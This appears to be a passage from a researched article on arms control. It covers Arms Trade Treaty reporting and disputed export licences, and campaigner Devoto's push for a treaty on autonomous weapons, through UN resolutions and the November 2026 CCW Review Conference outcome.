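In August 2026, the Association for Public Policies (APP) told the annual conference of the treaty's members that the ATT was one of the "key precedents" for the Global Framework for Through-life Conventional Ammunition Management. The General Assembly adopted this framework, a set of political commitments, in December 2023. APP argued that exporters assess the risk when they grant a licence, but ammunition can be diverted at any later stage, so controls have to continue through storage, use and disposal. It asked the treaty's implementation working group to study how the two agreements could support each other.

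The statement drew on a workshop that APP had held earlier that month in Puerto Iguazú, near where Argentina, Brazil and Paraguay meet. Participants wanted faster exchange of information and more standardised markings on ammunition, so that investigators could find where it was diverted.

APP's claim about the precedent is plausible, because the ATT had placed ammunition exports under binding rules a decade before the framework. The treaty's contribution is harder to judge, since APP traces the ammunition debate back to the 2000s. The statement names no speaker, so the claim can be attributed only to APP as an organization. It concerns ammunition rather than weapons in general.

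### Members, reports and disputed sales

The treaty had 118 members when that conference opened, according to the ATT Secretariat's *Final Report* (2026). Another 25 states had signed but not ratified it. One of them is the United States, the world's largest arms exporter, which told the UN in July 2019 that it did not intend to join. Russia and India have never signed. The members do include China and most of the large European exporters. EU countries alone account for about a quarter of the global arms trade, according to an EU estimate cited in The Brussels Times' *EU arms export rules face scrutiny as global conflicts sustain illicit trade* (2026).

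Members must report their arms exports and imports every year but may leave out commercially sensitive or national security information. According to the secretariat's figures in *Status of Reporting* (Nijs, 2026), members have submitted 87% of the reports due for 2015 but only 61% of those due for 2025. Governments have had a decade to send in the older reports, so this comparison exaggerates the decline. Measured at the first conference after each reporting year, the rate fell from 72% for 2015 to 54% for 2017 and has stayed between 54% and 64% since.

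The rise in secrecy is clearer. Governments withheld 8% of the 2015 reports from the public and 30% of the 2025 reports. Because so many reports are late or secret, the public can read fewer than half of those due for 2025. Many of the published reports give little detail. Control Arms' *Agenda Item 6* (2026) judged that only 23% of members had filed a meaningfully transparent report for 2024, although more members than in the previous year had listed specific types of weapon.

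Progress has also been slow on the treaty's provision on gender-based violence, for which Devoto and many others had lobbied. At their 2026 conference, members endorsed additional guidance on applying it. The ATT Secretariat's *Future-Proofing the Arms Trade Treaty* (2026) lists two related events at the conference, both held by Latvia and Control Arms: the launch of an online course and a discussion of the "remaining gap" in assessments of gender-based violence.

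Critics' most serious charge is that members approve sales the treaty should prevent. The EU replied in general terms at the 2026 conference that its countries assess licences against legally binding risk criteria, using "transparent methodologies". They issued more than 31,000 licences in 2024. Even with common criteria, however, a government may still disregard an inconvenient result.

Britain, which uses much the same test, suspended about 30 licences for exports to Israel in September 2024 after finding a clear risk that Israel might use the equipment in serious violations of humanitarian law in Gaza. It made an exception for F-35 fighter parts supplied to a shared international pool, from which Israel could still draw. Ministers argued that they could not cut off Israel alone without disrupting the whole fleet, and that the disruption would endanger international peace and security.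 Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights organisation, challenged the exception, but the High Court in London dismissed the case in June 2025 and left the decision to ministers.

The British argument has some basis in Article 7, which requires exporters to consider peace and security as well as abuses. But if the benefits of a sale can offset a clear risk of war crimes, a government can identify that risk and still approve the export.

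## Autonomous weapons: Devoto's demands and the search for a treaty

In February 2020 Devoto was asking governments to ban autonomous weapons that, according to the Argentine news agency Télam, did not yet exist. The treaties on landmines, cluster munitions and the arms trade had dealt with weapons that armies already owned in large numbers.

### What Devoto asked for

Her fullest known statement on the subject comes from an interview with Télam, which Notife's *Buenos Aires* (2020) reprinted. She was hosting a global meeting of Stop Killer Robots that week. She called it "completely unacceptable" to delegate the decision to kill to a machine. She answered people who point out that robot soldiers feel no hunger, tiredness or pain by saying that they also have no room for compassion and cannot analyse a complex, changing situation in context. She accepted some autonomy in weapons as long as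 people kept meaningful human control over critical functions, which for the campaigners means selecting and attacking targets.

The argument about context is stronger than the one about compassion, since frightened or vengeful soldiers kill people whom a machine without emotions might spare. A man who walks towards a checkpoint with a rifle may be attacking, surrendering or handing in the weapon, and a soldier can shout at him and watch what he does. But this argument depends on how well software interprets such scenes, and it does so far better now than in 2020. Her first objection would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake.

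Two examples in the interview help show how the campaign distinguished autonomous weapons from remotely operated ones. It regarded a fixed South Korean robot that can identify, track and shoot intruders as a precursor of killer robots. It did not count the American drone that killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani in January 2020, because a person operated it, though from thousands of kilometres away. Neither example covers an operator who has ten seconds to approve each target a computer proposes, and a treaty would have to settle whether that is meaningful control.

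Devoto also called on "our countries", meaning Latin American governments, to lead the negotiations for a global treaty banning autonomous weapons. The region has its own disarmament treaty, the 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which prohibits nuclear weapons in Latin America and the Caribbean. Devoto is not on record as proposing a similar regional ban on autonomous weapons, and such a ban would not bind the countries doing most to develop them.

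She returned to the subject in October 2023, when a Spanish reporter met her at an event at UN headquarters in New York. According to La Marea's *La batalla contra los robots asesinos (1)*, she said the key demand was meaningful human control over weapons systems. She did not mention a ban in the remarks quoted. The change of emphasis may reflect the campaign's position as much as hers, since by then it was asking for a mixture of bans and rules. She had also already asked for human control in 2020.

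### The blinding-laser precedent

In the Télam interview, Devoto said the campaign wanted a preventive ban like the 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons, which rested on an understanding that the weapons would cause excessive harm. She did not name the landmine treaty or the cluster munition convention as a model.

The CCW's members adopted that ban as a protocol in Vienna in October 1995. It prohibits the use and transfer of laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. China had begun to market one, and the United States had been developing others, but no army had used them widely. The protocol is therefore a precedent for banning a weapon before it is widely used. Before the CCW's 2016 review conference, Human Rights Watch (2016) was also arguing for a preventive ban on autonomous weapons.

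It is a poor precedent for leaving the CCW, because the CCW's members agreed to it by consensus, with the major military powers taking part. Devoto did not say in the interview where governments should negotiate the new ban.

The laser ban also required armies to give up very little. They kept the lasers they valued, for measuring distances and guiding bombs, and the protocol does not cover blindness that those lasers cause incidentally. No army depended on blinding people. But autonomy could be useful in most kinds of combat, so a government that agreed to the laser ban in 1995 may have strong reasons to refuse a treaty on autonomous weapons now.

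### How autonomous weapons differ from mines and cluster munitions

Campaigners against autonomous weapons know of far fewer victims than the earlier campaigns, which could bring survivors to meet diplomats. Activists themselves say that drones able to strike independently have been used only in select instances, according to the Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Deen (2026), in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, connects the demand for a treaty with the drone wars in Ukraine and Sudan, including attacks that reportedly killed at least 19 people in Sudan over one weekend. But he does not establish that any of those drones chose its own targets, and a treaty on autonomy would not cover drones with human pilots. Better investigation may not help much, because although a surgeon can often recognise a landmine injury,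 a wound does not show whether a person or a program picked the target.

The campaigners reply that governments should act before there are many victims, and that delay would let the weapons spread. Stephen Hawking and other scientists warned in a 2015 open letter, which Télam quoted, that autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" because they need no costly or rare raw materials. The comparison links autonomous weapons to the small arms Devoto had worked on for years, though she did not make it herself in the interview.

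A second difficulty is that autonomy is a function that software can add to a tank, a fighter aircraft or a warship. A drone that needs an operator's approval to attack might no longer need it after an update, yet look the same. Docherty and Mary Wareham, a colleague at Human Rights Watch, set out the campaigners' answer in Just Security's *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations*. They say a treaty should ban systems that inherently lack meaningful human control and systems that target people, and should oblige governments to keep that control over all other weapons with some autonomy. This addresses the problem of definition better than the problem of cheating, because a government could join the treaty and keep the forbidden software ready to install. The landmine treaty has no inspectorate either, but researchers can at least find mines in the ground.

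Unlike cluster bombs, much of the technology also has civilian uses. The same cameras, chips and programs go into cars, farm machinery and warehouse robots. Martínez, the Argentine computer scientist who spoke to Télam alongside Devoto, noted that anyone can use freely available code to develop such systems without a large investment. Her point supports the warning about their spread, but it also suggests that a ban would be hard to enforce. Campaigners reply that they want to restrict weapons, not the underlying technology. The 1995 laser protocol supports their argument, since surgeons and surveyors kept using lasers after it was adopted.

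Some manufacturers say they can police their own customers. In 2022 Boston Dynamics, an American robot maker, joined five competitors in opposing the use of their products as weapons. Brendan Schulman, a vice-president at the company, told La Marea that it could sue a customer who broke its terms, or refuse to renew the software licence so that the robot stopped working. He said it had never needed to do either. Such controls depend on the seller being willing to enforce them, and another American company, Ghost Robotics, openly promotes its robot dogs for military use.

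Military value is the hardest difference for campaigners to answer, and Devoto acknowledged it in 2023. She said the countries that resist most are those that have invested heavily in the weapons, because they see an advantage in a soldier that needs no sleep or food and can withstand radiation and extreme temperatures. Campaigners answer that the advantage will not last once rivals have the same weapons, and that machines which spare a country's own soldiers make it easier to start a war. They also hope that stigma will restrain governments that refuse to join a treaty. These arguments may persuade a government that expects to lose an arms race, but they are less likely to persuade one that expects to win it or is already at war and short of soldiers.

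### Campaigning in Latin America

More than 80 campaigners from 35 countries attended the Buenos Aires meeting from 26 to 28 February 2020, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Global meeting in Buenos Aires*. APP hosted it, and Devoto led the local team. She also coordinated SEHLAC, a member of the campaign's steering committee. At the opening press conference she appeared with Jody Williams, who had shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize with the ICBL for the campaign against landmines. The speakers urged Argentina's newly elected government and others in the region to help launch negotiations. They also warned that people could use autonomous weapons to commit gender-based violence, an issue Devoto had long raised about guns.

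Clarín reported in its headline that the campaign was arriving "with a demand for the government", and Página/12 quoted Williams on machines that would decide who lives and who dies. During the week a small delegation met the defence minister, Agustín Rossi, the deputy foreign minister, Pablo Tettamanti, and two senior senators. The science ministry provided the venue, and the Senate issued a proclamation welcoming the meeting.

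At the meeting Devoto organised, diplomats from Argentina and Paraguay joined a session on the limits of the CCW talks and ways to negotiate a ban elsewhere. Her laser comparison does not support negotiating elsewhere, and Stop Killer Robots does not record what she thought of the idea.

In September 2022 Devoto took part in a panel in Paraguay after a screening of *Immoral Code*, a documentary about killer robots. TEDIC, a Paraguayan member of the campaign, reports in *Killer Robots* (2023) that it and Devoto used the visit to discuss the country's position with legislators and with officials from the foreign and interior ministries. TEDIC was worried that Paraguay, which already uses surveillance and control systems, might also buy autonomous weapons. *Killer Robots* does not say whether the talks changed the government's position.

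The region's most important initiative was a conference on autonomous weapons that Costa Rica held in San José on 23 and 24 February 2023. According to Article 36's *Latin American and Caribbean states lead the way towards a treaty* (2023), 33 states adopted the Belén Communiqué there, promising to work together for the "urgent negotiation" of a binding international instrument with prohibitions and regulations. The communiqué described meaningful human control as essential to prevent the further dehumanisation of warfare and to hold individuals and states responsible.

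It recognised the need to work in other multilateral forums as well as the CCW, but it did not choose a forum. Article 36, a British disarmament group, valued this because it made political work outside the CCW seem normal and involved Caribbean states that do not take part in the CCW. Docherty and Wareham went further and urged governments to leave the CCW. They argued that, with votes and enough political will, like-minded states had negotiated strong treaties on mines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons in 15 months or less.

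Devoto had asked for this kind of regional leadership three years earlier, but there is no record that she contributed to the communiqué. Human Rights Watch's *Digital Dehumanization Paves Way for Killer Robots* describes a meeting of 68 campaigners from 29 countries in Costa Rica shortly beforehand. Devoto may well have attended, given SEHLAC's place in the campaign, but that is a guess.

### The case for existing law and the CCW

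Some governments would rather rely on existing law and voluntary standards. In the same month as the Belén Communiqué, the United States proposed a nonbinding declaration of best practices for military AI. The Netherlands published a "call to action" after a conference it held with South Korea, and listed 57 countries as supporters. It warned that adopting AI too late could bring a military disadvantage, and adopting it too early, without enough testing, could cause unintended harm.

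The laws of war apply to every weapon, and they already require attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to avoid excessive civilian harm. Those who consider existing law sufficient argue that using an autonomous weapon is already illegal when a commander cannot stay within those limits, and that banning its use in other cases would gain nothing. The United States has also argued in Geneva that autonomy can make attacks more accurate and so protect civilians.

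Docherty and Wareham object that governments wrote this law for humans, not machines. Their objection is strongest for weapons that search a wide area for hours. A commander has to judge whether the expected civilian harm is excessive, which is hard without knowing which target the weapon will find or who will be near it. The objection is weaker for a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles at sea, where the target is predictable and civilians are usually absent. A treaty that bans some systems and regulates others could allow for this difference, so the case for relying on existing law counts more against a complete ban than against the treaty that campaigners now propose.

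Governments that prefer the CCW can also point to an agreement there in September 2026. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that nearly 130 countries had approved a text defining these weapons, as a first step towards possible treaty talks. According to Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, Stop Killer Robots accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text. Still, the major military powers accepted it.

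### Resolutions in New York

While states debated in the CCW, supporters of a treaty turned to the General Assembly. On 22 December 2023, the Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions (Human Rights Watch, 2024). Russia, India, Belarus and Mali voted against. The Assembly asked the secretary-general, António Guterres, to collect governments' views. In December 2024, it passed a second resolution by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, calling for informal consultations in New York (Klare, *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*).

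Ninety-six states attended those consultations in May 2025. That September, 42 states told the CCW's expert group that they were ready to negotiate from its draft. The Assembly's disarmament committee approved that year's resolution in November by 156 votes to 5, and the full Assembly voted on it in December, but the resolution did not order more consultations. Stop Killer Robots regretted this in *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), and called it "extremely disappointing" that the text did not reflect the majority's wish to start negotiations. In 2026, 163 states supported another resolution, according to the group's *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

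The 2013 vote that adopted the ATT had a similarly large majority, but it approved a finished treaty, whereas none of the first three resolutions on autonomous weapons committed anyone to negotiate one. The 98 states that backed a binding instrument halfway through the CCW's Review Conference in November 2026 are a better measure of support for a treaty (Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Even that number is more than two-thirds of the CCW's 128 members, and a two-thirds vote was enough to settle disagreements in the landmine negotiations.

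### The Review Conference of November 2026

Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026, when he leaves office. In August he and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross jointly appealed for rules. The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) quotes the warning that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line". The Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November, was the last obvious chance to meet his deadline.

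Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations beforehand. On the first day Russia blocked the agenda. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen that the dispute was over the European Union's right to speak, and that it made the whole week's talks informal.

Magnus Løvold of Lex International, a Geneva organisation that supports a treaty, gives the fullest account of the bargaining in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). He describes how the proposal, at first for a binding protocol by 2028, was weakened. By Thursday evening all its main provisions were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording, and one suggested change would have replaced "negotiate" with "consider and formulate". On Friday a "framework protocol" appeared in the draft, though hardly anyone seemed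 to know what that meant. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning the draft proposed to negotiate an "instrument" that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate", and by half past three all of them were gone.

The final text commits the CCW's members to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028. Løvold blames the United States as well as Russia, though he says Russia made the last objections. The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* also names Israel among the opponents.

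Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", while admitting that people could see the glass as half full or half empty. Her optimism has some precedent. In 2002 CCW members agreed to negotiate an instrument on explosive remnants of war without saying whether it would be binding, and a year later adopted a binding protocol. But that mandate did include the word "negotiate", and no major power was determined to block a result. This time any member can block a binding result as late as 2028.

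Løvold concludes that states that want rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. Rauf, more cautiously, thinks a process like the one on cluster munitions depends on what the next two years produce and on whether supporters are willing to change forum. Austria, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand, four of the seven states behind the proposal in Geneva, have done so before, as members of the core group that led the cluster munition talks.

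It is uncertain whether Argentina would join them. In 2020 Télam counted it among 30 states that had called for a ban in the CCW, but the government that campaigners lobbied in Buenos Aires left office in December 2023. Argentina did not sponsor the 2025 resolution, although Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and several other Latin American countries did, and it was not one of the seven states that proposed negotiations in 2026. A government can support a treaty without sponsoring anything, so Argentina may not have changed its mind, but it does not seem to have taken the leading role Devoto asked for.
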